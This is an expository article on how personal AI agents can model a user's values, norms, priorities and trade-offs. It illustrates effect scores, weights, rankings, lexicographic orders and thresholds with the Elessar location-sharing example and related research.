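# Modelling a user's values and their trade-offs so that an AI system can act on them

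## What a model of a user's values contains

A value model represents what one person considers important, in a form that a computer system can use when it acts for that person. The system needs one whenever no available action serves everything the person cares about. For example, a phone assistant that shares its user's location with friends brings the user company and attention but reduces their privacy. Users differ in how much privacy they would give up for company, and the same user would give up different amounts at a conference and on a night out. Much of the work on value models comes from multiagent systems, the branch of computer science that studies software agents acting for different people. Machine learning, argumentation theory and moral philosophy have also contributed.

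*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) explains its framework for personal agents with a story that illustrates most of the vocabulary. Frank is a student who uses Gimli, an imaginary app that shares his location to keep him in touch with friends and family. Gimli can share it with everyone, common friends, the people Frank is with, or particular individuals. Frank enjoys sharing and likes the recognition it brings. He has also promised his mother, Grace, that she will know his location whenever he is away from home.

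Frank travels to Yale for a Math Olympiad, and Gimli posts this publicly. Grace learns where he is, and Frank gains pleasure and recognition but loses some privacy and security. On another trip, Frank meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. Harold values privacy and has forbidden Frank to share Harold's location publicly. Because the two are together, any public post about Frank's location would also reveal Harold's, so Gimli tells only Grace. The paper gives a full numerical calculation for this choice.

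Pleasure, recognition, privacy and security are *values*, which are things a person considers important across many situations. A *norm* is a rule about what someone should or should not do in a situation. Frank's promise is a commitment, which Ajmeri and colleagues break into a subject (Frank), an object (Grace), a condition (he is away from home) and a consequence (he keeps her informed). Harold's demand is a prohibition, which has the same four parts, but its consequence is something Frank must avoid. A *goal* is a state of affairs the user wants the assistant to bring about, in this case staying connected. The *context* consists of features such as place, company and activity, so Harold's arrival changes the context even if Frank doesn't move. Harold is also a *stakeholder*, someone other than the user whom the assistant's action affects.

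In this literature, people can have "preferences" among options or among values. Frank may prefer a public post to a post for friends, and he may also prefer pleasure to privacy. A preference among values reflects their *priority*, which is how important each value is to a person relative to the others. A value model uses a person's priorities to infer which option they would prefer.

### Why norms do not settle the choice

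An assistant that only obeyed norms could not choose between Frank's options at the Olympiad, though it would be much simpler to build. A public post and a friends-only post would both keep his promise to Grace, but they differ in how much pleasure and recognition Frank gets and how much privacy and security he gives up. Norms are also not enough in Times Square, where Harold has ruled out only public sharing. Sharing with common friends would break neither norm, provided Grace is among them, but it would still tell a whole circle of acquaintances where Harold is.

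Norms can also conflict. Ajmeri's 2019 doctoral dissertation, *Engineering Multiagent Systems for Ethics Aware and Privacy Respecting Social Computing*, describes a phone assistant whose user, Alice, has committed herself both to answering her friend Bob's calls and to keeping her phone silent in important meetings. The phone should stay silent if Bob wants to chat, but if he is calling from a car accident, it should ring and the assistant should explain the interruption to Alice's colleagues. Alice's commitments are the same in both cases, so the assistant has to weigh how much the call matters to Bob's safety against the intrusion on everyone in the room. Ajmeri draws on Dechesne and colleagues' idea that norms require actions and values provide the reasons for them. An assistant that has a model of those values can judge when to break a norm.

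Ajmeri and colleagues call norm compliance a "weak standard for ethicality", and their agents may violate a norm that conflicts with another norm or with what the people involved care about. Singh goes further in *Engineering Ethical Multiagent Systems*, a set of lecture slides from the same group. He counts a system of people and agents as ethical if its outcomes align with their value preferences. Norms are not part of this test and serve only as working rules for putting those preferences into practice.

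I would not read this as a reason to throw norms away, and neither would they.

Without norms, an agent would need a complete understanding of everyone's values to act well, and Ajmeri and colleagues consider that understanding hard to achieve. For example, because of the promise to Grace, Gimli doesn't have to work out on every trip how worried she is likely to be.

### The five parts

To choose for Frank, a value model needs a list of values, effect scores, priorities, a rule for context and a decision rule. Papers group and name these parts differently, and some leave one implicit.

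An assistant can only weigh effects on the values in its list, so getting the other parts of the model right can't make up for a missing value. Gimli works with four values. If its designers had left out security, the assistant's only reason to share Frank's location in a hurricane would be the fun of posting about it.

An *effect score* states how far an option promotes or demotes one value. Without such scores, an assistant could record perfectly how much Harold values privacy and still post his whereabouts, since nothing in the model would connect posting with a loss of privacy. Effect scores are easy to confuse with priorities, and *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) defines the two as separate functions. In its coffee example, someone who cares little about taste drinks both good and bad cups, while someone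 with high standards sends the bad one back. Both drinkers may give the bad cup the same low score for taste, but they behave differently because taste matters more to one of them.

Users differ in their priorities. A model can record these as a ranking, as limits that an option must respect, or as *weights*, which are numbers that multiply the effect scores and so set how much of one value is exchanged for another. A person's *value profile* is the record of their priorities over a set of values. Without such a record, an assistant would have to treat Frank and Harold alike, so it would either expose Harold or deny Frank a pleasure he is happy to give something up for.

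Context can change both a user's priorities and the effects of actions on their values. Ajmeri and colleagues attach a context to every priority they store, so the entry (pleasure ≻ privacy, olympiad) means that Frank puts pleasure above privacy at the Olympiad, but not necessarily elsewhere. Effects also vary in their sample profile of one survey respondent, where sharing with everyone while hiking alone scores 1 for security, but the respondent wants to share with no one when at a conference with co-workers. An assistant with no rule for context would apply its policy for Yale in Times Square too.

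Finally, a *decision rule* turns effect scores and priorities into a chosen action. Without one, the model describes Frank, but the assistant can't use it to decide what to do. Different rules can lead to different actions from the same scores and priorities. Elessar's rule balances the total benefit of an option against the largest single loss it causes. Wyner and colleagues use a filter that accepts an outcome only if its score on each value is at least as high as the importance the person gives that value. An outcome that scores one level too low on privacy therefore fails however much recognition it brings, whereas under a weighted sum, enough recognition could make up the difference. Two actions may both pass the filter, and Wyner and colleagues leave the choice between them to future work.

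### Where the parts came from

The idea that a decision depends on how a person orders their values entered computer science largely through the study of argument. In 1995, Phan Minh Dung represented a dispute as a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. In his scheme, an attack succeeds unless another argument defeats the attacker. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), Bench-Capon objected that this does not fit moral and political disputes, where people can accept each other's arguments as sound and still disagree about which value matters more. For example, one person may want higher income tax for the sake of equality, while another wants lower tax to reward enterprise.

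A year later, Bench-Capon gave a fuller version in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*. Each argument now promotes one value, and an "audience" is an ordering of the values. Argument A defeats argument B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's. Bench-Capon applies this to a case from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, enters Carla's house and takes some of hers to save his life. The argument that Hal may do so promotes life. An objection that he infringes Carla's property rights attacks it, and a reply that he can compensate her attacks the objection. Hal is justified in taking the insulin whichever value the audience ranks first. If the argument that nobody should die for being too poor to pay is added, the duty to compensate holds only for audiences that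 rank property above life, but Hal is still justified for every audience.

This means some choices do not depend on the user's priorities, so an assistant does not need to ask about them in those cases. Bench-Capon also treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest, to keep out wishful thinking. Harold, for example, decides how much his privacy matters to him, but his preferences do not determine whether strangers can see a post. In a later survey, *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon trace this distinction to the philosopher John Searle. Beliefs have to fit the one actual world, but people act to make the world fit what they want, so fully informed and fully rational people can still disagree about what to do.

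The original framework ties each argument to a single value, which is a limitation for location sharing, where one action affects several values at once. *Preference-based argumentation* generalises the framework to arguments that promote several values.

Value-sensitive design is a less formal approach, which *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, describes as a way to account for human values throughout the design of a technology by combining conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. The Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design* includes questions about whom a design affects and how to handle trade-offs among competing values. Designers normally answer such questions once for all users, but a system with a value model must answer some of them for each user as it runs.

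Ajmeri's dissertation describes how Elessar grew out of personal agents that reasoned about norms but had no explicit values. Arnor, from 2017, gave developers a method for modelling what a user and the people nearby expect of an app. Poros, from 2018, let an agent that broke a norm reveal the circumstances, so that other agents could take them into account. In simulations of ringing phones, about 82 to 83 per cent of Poros agents perceived actions as complying with norms, against 61 to 64 per cent of agents that learned from sanctions alone. The researchers set the agents' payoffs, so the figures show that the mechanism works under those assumptions but are weak evidence of how people would react. Yumbo, Elessar's direct forerunner, then added values and priorities to handle cases where norms conflict or the people involved want different things.

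### Modelling values or predicting choices

A simpler assistant could record Frank's past choices and use them to predict his next ones, without representing his reasons.

The main argument against the shortcut is that it works poorly in new situations. Frank's choices at restaurants and airports reveal little about what he wants in a hurricane. With a value model, the assistant can work out how each option would affect his privacy and security there, and apply priorities it already has. How much this helps depends on how stable those priorities are across contexts. If each priority holds only in its own context, as in Elessar's notation, then one recorded at the Olympiad does not automatically apply in Times Square, and the model also needs a rule for deciding which contexts are similar. Someone must also supply scores for the options' effects in the new place.

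A value model also lets a system give reasons for its actions. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms* describes value-based reasoning as a way of explaining and justifying actions through value preferences. Gimli, for example, could tell Frank that it kept his post from his friends because Harold's privacy outweighed Frank's recognition. A system that only predicts choices can point to similar past choices, which explains less but may be enough for many users.

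The same structure lets the user correct specific errors in the model. Suppose Gimli keeps hiding Frank's location when he wants people to see it. Gimli may have overestimated how much Frank cares about privacy, or how much a post exposes him. Each mistake needs a different correction, and either correction changes the assistant's behaviour across many situations. A pure predictor might need a separate correction for each situation.

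An alternative to modelling values is to predict the user's choices directly, which may work just as well in practice. Ajmeri and colleagues themselves cite a finding by Naeini and colleagues that a few observed privacy decisions are enough to predict a person's preferences accurately. If so, a system may get most of the benefit without a list of values. A predictor also picks up habits and unspoken rules that a value model leaves out, and it avoids the errors a value model can make about how an action affects the user's values or which values the user puts first.

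Elessar's experiments don't show whether a value model works better than a direct predictor of choices. The 58 students whose answers seeded the simulations chose their sharing policies after reading which values each option would promote or demote, which may well have led them to think in those terms. The simulations then compared four ways of choosing a policy from value preferences, none of which was a direct predictor of choices. A fair comparison would test both systems on *held-out choices*, real decisions that the builders did not use to construct either system, including decisions in places the user has never been.

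## Choosing the values and scoring how each option affects them

Such a test requires a value model, and the first decision in building one is which values to include. Designers can take a list from a general theory of what people care about, or study one domain and draw up a list for it.

### General lists

In 1973 the psychologist Milton Rokeach published a survey of 36 values. Half are terminal values, which are end states such as security, freedom or happiness, and half are instrumental values, which are ways of behaving, such as honesty. In one version of the form, the *Rokeach Values Survey*, respondents tick the five terminal values that matter most to them, rank those five, and then turn to the instrumental values. Rokeach wanted a reasonably complete set that applied everywhere, but admitted that he could not yet claim to have one (quoted in Schwartz, 1994). His lists also give a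 designer little idea of how the values relate to each other.

Shalom Schwartz, another psychologist, supplied those relations. According to de Wet (2022), he first drew heavily on Rokeach's lists, but by 1994 had replaced them with a theory of how values fit together. *Basic Human Values* distinguishes ten values that Schwartz believes people in all cultures recognise: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values express similar motivations and opposite values conflict. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) conflicts with conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) conflicts with self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Schwartz (2022) considers some conflicts between single values,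 such as tradition and hedonism, nearly universal.

Schwartz's circle of values is useful as a checklist. If a user says that both tradition and hedonism matter enormously to them, an assistant should probably ask a follow-up question. But the assistant can't use the circle to work out how an action affects each value, because Schwartz derived it from people's ratings of how important each value is to them. A photo of Frank dancing at a family wedding might promote tradition and hedonism at once.

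Schwartz's ten values are also too few for some purposes. They don't include privacy, which is at stake every time Gimli posts. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, recommend his theory as a starting point but think the values are usually too abstract to connect directly to behaviour. Someone still has to decide what "security" means when the options are a public post and a post for friends. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2026), a review, finds the same problem in AI guidelines, whose vague wording leaves developers to interpret the values themselves.

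### Lists built for one domain

In *Axies* (2021), Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues proposed a method for finding the values that matter in one context. In *What values should an agent align with?* (2022), they compared its results with Schwartz's list of values. They call a value context-specific if it applies in a context and is defined to fit that context. On social media, for example, physical health mostly does not apply, but privacy does, and it means control over how others collect, process and spread information about you.

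Axies starts from a large collection of written opinions from people in the relevant context. The values in them are often implicit. One Dutch resident argued that nursing homes should admit visitors again during the Covid-19 pandemic because loneliness and isolation were killing more people than the virus. A reader can infer that this person values mental health, though they never use the phrase.

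In the first phase, exploration, each annotator in a small group works alone. Nobody can read tens of thousands of opinions, so software chooses which ones to show. It converts every opinion, and every value the annotator has recorded so far, into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then picks the opinion farthest from everything the group has seen and from the values this annotator has recorded, since it is the most likely to bring up something new. The annotator adds a value with a name and some keywords, edits an existing one, or moves on. They stop when several new opinions in a row lead to no changes.

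The group then combines its lists, and the software presents pairs of values, starting with the most similar. The people who recorded the two values explain what they meant, and the group merges the values, rewords them to clarify the difference, or leaves them unchanged. Finally, the group checks each remaining value against Schwartz's criteria for a value, except the criterion that values transcend contexts, and writes a goal that defines it. For example, the goal for economic prosperity was "Being able to pay and afford what you need".

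Six annotators tested the method in two groups of three. Each group drew up one list of values from 59,461 opinions about lifting Covid-19 restrictions and another from 3,221 opinions about a Dutch municipality's energy policy. Exploration took each person a little over an hour per context, and consolidation took up to two hours. Each list contained 9 to 14 values. The energy lists included landscape preservation, energy independence and regional benefits, which are not in Schwartz's list of values.

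Two policy experts, who did not know which list each value came from, then rated how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about that value. They rated the values from each context as more useful in that context than either Schwartz's values or those from the other context. Another 72 people, recruited online, used the lists to label opinions. They applied the Axies values more often than Schwartz's and agreed with each other more about where those values applied, although agreement was low for every list.

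Liscio and colleagues conjectured that ordinary people would find it easier to choose between context-specific values, but the evidence is mixed. The online participants found Schwartz's values about as clear as the Covid-19 values and clearer than the energy values. The evidence that different groups produce consistent lists is also fairly weak, because it is mainly that every value in one list shared at least one labelled opinion with some value in the other. The annotators were all values researchers aged 20 to 35 who lived in the Netherlands. Most importantly for a personal assistant, the study tested whether people could label opinions with these values, but not whether the lists could predict a person's choices.

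The method also depends on whose opinions go into it. Liscio and colleagues point out that values drawn from residents' opinions may not cover those of healthcare workers. Similarly, if the designers of a location app collected only parents' opinions, they would hear a lot about safety and perhaps little about independence.

Kayal avoided this in *Normative Social Applications* (2017), a doctoral thesis on sharing location within families, by studying both parents and children of primary school age. He used focus groups and cultural probes, which are materials participants use to record their daily lives. From the results he built a model in which values connect what families do with their concerns and limitations. The values in his work include friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility. Ajmeri and colleagues chose their four values (pleasure, privacy, recognition and security)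 by judging what was relevant to an app like Gimli.

The list of values affects what an assistant can take into account. When Gimli tells Grace where Frank is, Elessar's model counts a loss of privacy. With Kayal's values, it could also count a loss of independence, and perhaps a gain in responsibility because Frank has kept his promise. Frank might be happy for his mother to know where he is but still dislike being checked on, which Gimli can't represent well with Elessar's four values.

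### When two values record the same harm

A list of every value that could matter may include two that cover the same effect, and a model that adds up scores will then count that effect twice.

Suppose a public post would let a stranger find Frank at his hotel, while a post for friends would not. Frank would enjoy the public post more. In this made-up example, all the values have equal weight:

| | Public post | Friends-only post |
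|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | +5 | +1 |
| Privacy: a stranger could find Frank | −3 | 0 |
| **Total with two values** | **+2** | **+1** |
| Security: the same stranger could find Frank | −3 | 0 |
| **Total with three values** | **−1** | **+1** |

Adding security as a value reverses the choice only because the designer has now counted the stranger twice. The stranger is no more dangerous than before, and Frank doesn't mind him any more than he did.

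Scoring a post as reducing both privacy and security isn't double counting if the harms are different. For example, the post might show Frank's classmates that he skipped their party and show a thief that his room is empty. A designer can check whether the harms are different by imagining that one disappears. Without the thief, Frank's classmates would still know he skipped the party, so the privacy score should stay the same. In the table, however, removing the stranger should bring both scores to zero.

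In Elessar, each value is rated independently, so nothing in the procedure catches the same harm being counted under two values. General lists carry the same risk, because neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle overlap. *Toward refining the theory of basic human values* (2012) reports that statistical tests often cannot clearly separate power from achievement, so a post that wins Frank praise might score on both. In the study by Liscio and colleagues, people gave an average rating of 1.67 out of 5 for how easy it was to tell conformity from tradition.

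Values can also overlap in lists made for a single domain. One Axies group recorded fairness as a single energy value, while the other recorded equal opportunities and regional benefits, which together mean much the same thing. If a designer gave every value the same weight, fairness would count for roughly twice as much with the second list. The designer could merge the overlapping values, narrow their definitions so that each harm falls under only one, or reduce their weights. A decision rule based only on the largest single loss would not have this problem, since repeating a loss doesn't make it larger. Elessar's rule also uses a sum, so it can still count the same loss twice.

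### From signs to numbers

The crudest effect score is a plus or minus sign showing whether an option promotes or demotes a value. Frank's public post from the Olympiad promotes pleasure and recognition and demotes privacy and security. These signs are easy to record, and people will often agree on them. But a friends-only post probably gets the same four signs, so an assistant that had only the signs could not choose between the two posts.

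Many systems therefore use numbers on a fixed scale. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) scores actions from −1 to 1 in order to choose rules for a whole society. Each action gets two scores per value, one for doing it and one for not doing it. In the paper's example, an agent whose path is blocked by rubbish can clean it up or kick it aside. For civility, cleaning it up scores 0.8 and not cleaning it up scores 0, because the rubbish isn't the agent's own. For timeliness, the scores are −0.5 and 0.5. The two scores for one value can't both be positive or both be negative, since it would make no sense to praise someone both for doing an action and for not doing it.

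Serramia and colleagues score a rule that makes cleaning compulsory by subtracting the score for not cleaning from the score for cleaning and halving the result. The rule scores 0.4 for civility and −0.5 for timeliness. Scoring omissions would help Gimli too. Staying silent doesn't reduce Frank's privacy, but when he is away from home it breaks his promise and leaves Grace worrying.

The researchers chose these numbers by judgement, and a different researcher might have given cleaning 0.6. A more basic difficulty is that scores for different values need a common scale before anyone can add them.

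*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) formally defines how to score options against values. Let E be the set of options or outcomes to compare. An *alignment function* for a value v assigns each e in E a real number A_v(e), which is its effect score on that value. If A_v(e) ≤ A_v(e′), then e′ promotes v at least as much as e does. A *grounding* is the full set of alignment functions for a list of values, G(e) = (A_1(e), …, A_m(e)), and gives the effect scores of e on all of them.

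Their example is a traveller who cares about efficiency and sustainability and can take one of two routes. The short route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency, based on travel time, and −2.0 for sustainability, based on fuel. The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Scores are negative because time and fuel are costs. The traveller considers efficiency twice as important, so the model doubles the efficiency score and adds the sustainability score:

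- City centre: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6
- Motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

The motorway wins, even though it is worse for the value the traveller cares about more, because it saves so much fuel.

Suppose someone measures fuel in a unit twice as large, so that the sustainability scores become −1.0 and −0.6. With the same two-to-one weights, the city centre scores −4.6 and the motorway −4.8, so the traveller switches to the city centre, although nothing about the routes or the traveller has changed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that results depend on the units of measurement. "Efficiency matters twice as much" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units, and anyone who changes a unit has to change the weight as well.

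Elessar removes the units by dividing each loss by the gap between the best and worst available options on that value. As a result, the worst option for privacy always loses the full weight of privacy, whether it exposes Frank's exact address or only slightly more than the alternatives do. If all the options are nearly equal on privacy, the assistant will therefore treat a trivial difference as a large one.

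Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues score a sequence of actions by adding up the scores of its steps. This suits a road trip, where the fuel used on each stretch adds up to the total. It works less well for location sharing, because ten posts that each reveal very little can together reveal where someone lives and when they are out.

### Learning effect scores from comparisons

Most people would struggle to say how efficient a train journey is on a scale from −1 to 1, but they can usually say which of two journeys is more efficient. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, use answers of this kind to learn a function that scores journeys. They assume that the probability of someone judging e to be more efficient than e′ is

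exp A(e) / (exp A(e) + exp A(e′)).

The probability is one half when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the gap in favour of e grows. With scores of −1.8 and −2.1, the model predicts that about 57 per cent of answers will favour the first journey. A learning algorithm adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the answers, and the function can then score journeys that nobody has compared.

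Each question must concern only one value. The system can learn how journeys affect efficiency by asking "Which journey is more efficient?", but answers to "Which journey would you take?" also depend on people's priorities. The researchers later use this second kind of answer to learn how much weight people give each value.

Comparisons only put journeys in order, but a weighted sum also requires the distances between them. The formula estimates these distances from how consistently people answer, so if nearly everyone picks the same journey, the model infers a large gap. That is a reasonable assumption for close calls, but people can also be unanimous about small differences, such as whether a journey of 61 minutes takes longer than one of 60.

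### Shared or personal scores

Designers can score effects once for everyone or separately for each user, but separate scoring quickly becomes impractical. Gimli has four sharing policies and four values, so a user would have to give 16 ratings in each context. Just three kinds of place and three kinds of companion make nine contexts, which would require 144 ratings, and the user would still have to say what they find important.

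Some effects are the same for everyone. Whether strangers can see a post depends on the app's settings, and a car uses the same amount of fuel whatever its driver thinks about the climate. Shared scores also let us compare people, because "Harold gives privacy more weight than Frank does" is meaningful only if privacy measures the same thing for both. But pleasure has to be scored separately for each person, since Frank enjoys a public post that Harold would hate.

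Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone in a domain understands its values in roughly the same way, but they acknowledge that this can fail. For example, one person may think fairness means that people give as much as they take, while another thinks it means that everyone does the same amount of work. Their 2025 paper includes a way to check the assumption. The method calculates the share of comparisons that the shared function gets wrong for each person, averages these shares, and subtracts the average from 1 to get the function's *coherence*. A coherence of 1 means the function fits every answer. But because coherence is based on an average, a high figure can hide someone whom the function fits very badly. If the function matched nine people perfectly and got all of a tenth person's answers wrong, its coherence would still be 0.9.

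People who hold the same value can disagree about whether an action promotes it. In an example from Tzeng and Dignum, one person defends a polluting factory because its jobs are good for the community, and another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community. If an assistant scored the factory as a gain for the community, it could not represent the second person by changing the value's weight, because a positive weight never turns a gain into a loss.

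Privacy is especially prone to this kind of confusion. Liscio and colleagues note that it can mean freedom from intrusion or control over information about oneself. Suppose Harold cares about freedom from intrusion and Frank about control. If Frank tells a hundred friends which café he is in, he loses no privacy as he understands it, because he chose to tell them. Harold would count the same post as a loss of privacy, because he would expect some of the friends to turn up and disturb him. If Gimli measures privacy by counting how many people can see a post, it will infer that Frank cares little about privacy and start posting without asking him. Frank will be furious, because he wants to decide what is shared. Gimli could respond by giving privacy more weight, but then it would start hiding the posts he wants people to see.

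Changing the weights won't fix this, because Gimli is scoring the wrong thing. Gimli could ask Frank what he would count as a loss of privacy, or its designers could replace privacy with two values, control and solitude. The designers would then have to make sure that an unwanted visitor at the café didn't count against both.

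## Expressing priorities as rankings, weights or limits

Once the effect scores measure what Frank cares about, Gimli still needs information about how much each value matters to Frank. Rankings, limits and weights differ in how much work they require from Frank and in which of his choices they can reproduce.

Gimli can rule out some options before it knows any of its user's priorities. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir compare options that score (5, 0), (7, 2) and (6, 3) on two values. Nobody who cares about these values has a reason to choose (5, 0), because (7, 2) is better on both. But (7, 2) and (6, 3) each score higher than the other on one value. Both are *Pareto-optimal*, which means that no other option is better on one value without being worse on the other.

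Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues design protocols for organisations such as fire departments. They compute all the Pareto-optimal protocols and let the organisation choose one, because they think it is hard to define a formula that perfectly represents its preferences among values. A fire department may only have to choose once, but Frank would have to choose every time he posted.

### Rankings

In a partial ranking, Frank places some values above others and leaves some pairs uncompared. He might put both privacy and security above recognition without comparing privacy with security. This ranking helps Gimli judge posts that trade privacy for recognition, but not a post that gives up privacy for security so that a rescuer can find Frank. Serramia and colleagues use a full ranking to choose rules for a society, which gives every value a place and allows ties. With a partial ranking, they would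 have to make arbitrary assumptions about values that nobody had compared. A tie is more informative than a missing comparison, since Frank must have decided that the two values matter equally.

A full ranking still leaves many trade-offs unresolved. Suppose Gimli scores privacy and pleasure from 0 to 1, and Frank ranks privacy higher, meaning that a gain in privacy matters more to him than an equal gain in pleasure. An option that gains 0.4 in privacy and loses 0.3 in pleasure is better for him, whatever the exact weights. But suppose telling some friends where he is would lose him 0.1 in privacy and gain him 0.6 in pleasure. Gimli should tell them if privacy matters twice as much to Frank as pleasure, but not if it matters ten times as much. Frank ranks privacy above pleasure in both cases, so Gimli also needs to know how much pleasure would make up for a small loss of privacy.

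The rubbish example from Serramia and colleagues has the same gap. Their society ranks civility above timeliness and chooses among three rules. They count civility twice as much as timeliness, but other numbers fit the same ranking:

| Rule | Civility | Timeliness | Total if civility counts 1.05 times as much | Twice as much | 6 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People must clean up rubbish in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.08 | **0.3** | 1.9 |
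| People must clean up all the rubbish they see | 0.5 | −1 | −0.48 | 0 | **2.0** |
| People may kick rubbish aside | −1 | 1 | **−0.05** | −1 | −5 |

If the society has to adopt one of these rules, its ranking is compatible with any of them.

### Strict priority

A system can settle all these cases from the ranking alone if it treats the ranking as strict. It picks the options that are best on the top value, uses the next value only to break ties among them, and continues down the list. This is called a *lexicographic* order, because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Its algorithms look for behaviour that earns the most of the top reward, and use the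 next reward only to choose among behaviours that tie. The paper's motivating example is Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which put a robot's duty not to harm people above its duty to obey them.

Strict priority suits someone who would never trade any privacy for any amount of recognition. It suits Frank badly, because lower-ranked values count only when options tie on the higher ones, and exact ties are rare on a fine scale. If privacy came first and Gimli measured it by the number of viewers, Gimli would never post, because posting always brings more viewers than not posting.

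Treating small differences as ties lets a lower priority decide, but it can make preferences circular. Suppose Gimli prefers options with fewer viewers, but ignores differences of fewer than five and chooses by Frank's pleasure instead. Three options reach 0, 4 and 8 people and give Frank pleasure of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. Reaching 4 people beats reaching nobody, and reaching 8 beats reaching 4, because Frank's pleasure decides both comparisons. But reaching nobody beats reaching 8, because that difference is too large to ignore, so Gimli has no best option.

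Strict priority has attracted interest in self-driving cars, where engineers often combine safety, legality, efficiency and comfort into one weighted score. Iowa State University describes an alternative, the "rulebooks" of Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli, which rank the competing goals. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which a car learned to behave differently depending on how the researchers ordered safety, comfort and achievement.

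A single weighted score can reproduce strict priority if the weights are far enough apart. Suppose privacy changes in steps of 0.1, pleasure ranges from 0 to 1, and pleasure has a weight of 1. If privacy has a weight above 10, one step of privacy outweighs the largest possible gain in pleasure. But if privacy can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, no weight is large enough for every case. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) therefore proposes a single function that approximates the strict order.

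### Minimum limits

A limit sets how badly an option may do on one value before it becomes unacceptable. Harold's ban on public posts works as a limit. Wyner and colleagues' filter consists entirely of limits, although they call the numbers weights.

In their example, a person sets lower limits of 1 on value Q and 2 on value P. Four outcomes score (2, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (1, 3) on Q and P. Only (2, 1) fails, because its score on P is too low. The filter does not favour (3, 2) over (2, 2), although (3, 2) is better on Q and no worse on P. If every outcome failed, this strict version of the filter would not identify the least bad one either.

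Limits capture the idea of having enough of something. Wyner and colleagues criticise models in which promoting a value always counts in favour of an action, even when the person already has plenty of it. They point out that one beer can promote happiness, but eight will lead to a hangover.

Limits also repair strict priority. Suppose privacy comes first but counts only up to 0.9. If silence and a post for five friends both score above 0.9 on privacy, the system picks whichever Frank would enjoy more. This rule can't produce the circle described above, because it compares every option with the same fixed limit. But the cutoff is sharp, so a post that scores 0.89 loses to one that scores 0.90, however much more Frank would enjoy the first.

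Systems that learn by trial and error have difficulty following such rules. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) explain that the rules don't fit the field's standard tool, the Bellman equation, which calculates an action's value from the situations it leads to. Earlier methods therefore had no theoretical guarantees, and some failed to reach their goal. Tercan and Prabhu propose practical fixes and a different learning algorithm that they say could solve these problems.

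A limit can also apply to the difference between two actions. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) describes an agent that subtracts one action's score from the other's on each of its duties, then checks whether the differences meet minimum levels it has learned from example cases. A rule of this kind for Gimli might rank a post above silence if the post gains at least 2 points of security and loses no more than 1 point of privacy. No gain in security, however large, would then justify a greater loss of privacy. Finding enough cases to learn the rules from is difficult.

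### Weights that sum to one

Weights demand the most information, because they fix a rate of exchange between every pair of values. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give each value a weight between 0 and 1, and a person's weights sum to one. They then calculate a weighted sum, as in the traveller's choice of route:

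score = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₘAₘ.

Requiring the weights to sum to one doesn't restrict which choices they can express, since only their ratios matter. Weights of 2 for privacy and 1 for pleasure lead to the same choices as ⅔ and ⅓. In both cases, Frank should accept a loss of 0.1 in privacy only if he gains more than 0.2 in pleasure.

A weighted sum handles small losses well, but it can't represent some reasonable compromises. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on privacy and pleasure. Someone might well choose the third because they don't want to give up either value completely. But no weights that sum to one can produce this choice. At least one weight must be 0.5 or more, so one of the first two options scores at least 0.5, while the third always scores 0.4.

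The tests by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues could not reveal this problem because the simulated people's preferences were generated from weights. The method agreed with about 97 per cent of their comparisons in a firefighting simulation and 91 per cent in a driving one. This is good evidence that the method can reproduce preferences based on weights, but not that real people's preferences work this way. The researchers leave non-linear models to future work.

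### Turning a ranking into weights

Few people could say whether privacy deserves a weight of 0.4 or 0.5. A common shortcut is to ask for a ranking and convert it into numbers. If there are four values, the top one gets 4 points and the others get 3, 2 and 1.

A user who ranks four values has supplied only their order. Converting the ranking to 4, 3, 2 and 1 points assumes that the steps between neighbouring values are equal, and it makes the top value exactly four times as important as the bottom one. Adding a fifth value at the bottom changes the points to 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The top value then counts 1.25 times as much as the second instead of 1.33 times, although the user has not changed their mind about either.

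Serramia and colleagues convert rankings differently, giving each value one point more than all the lower values combined, so that four values get 8, 4, 2 and 1 points. They acknowledge that no conversion is universally right. *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor, 2009) describes another conversion, the rank order centroid, which averages all the sets of weights that fit the ranking.

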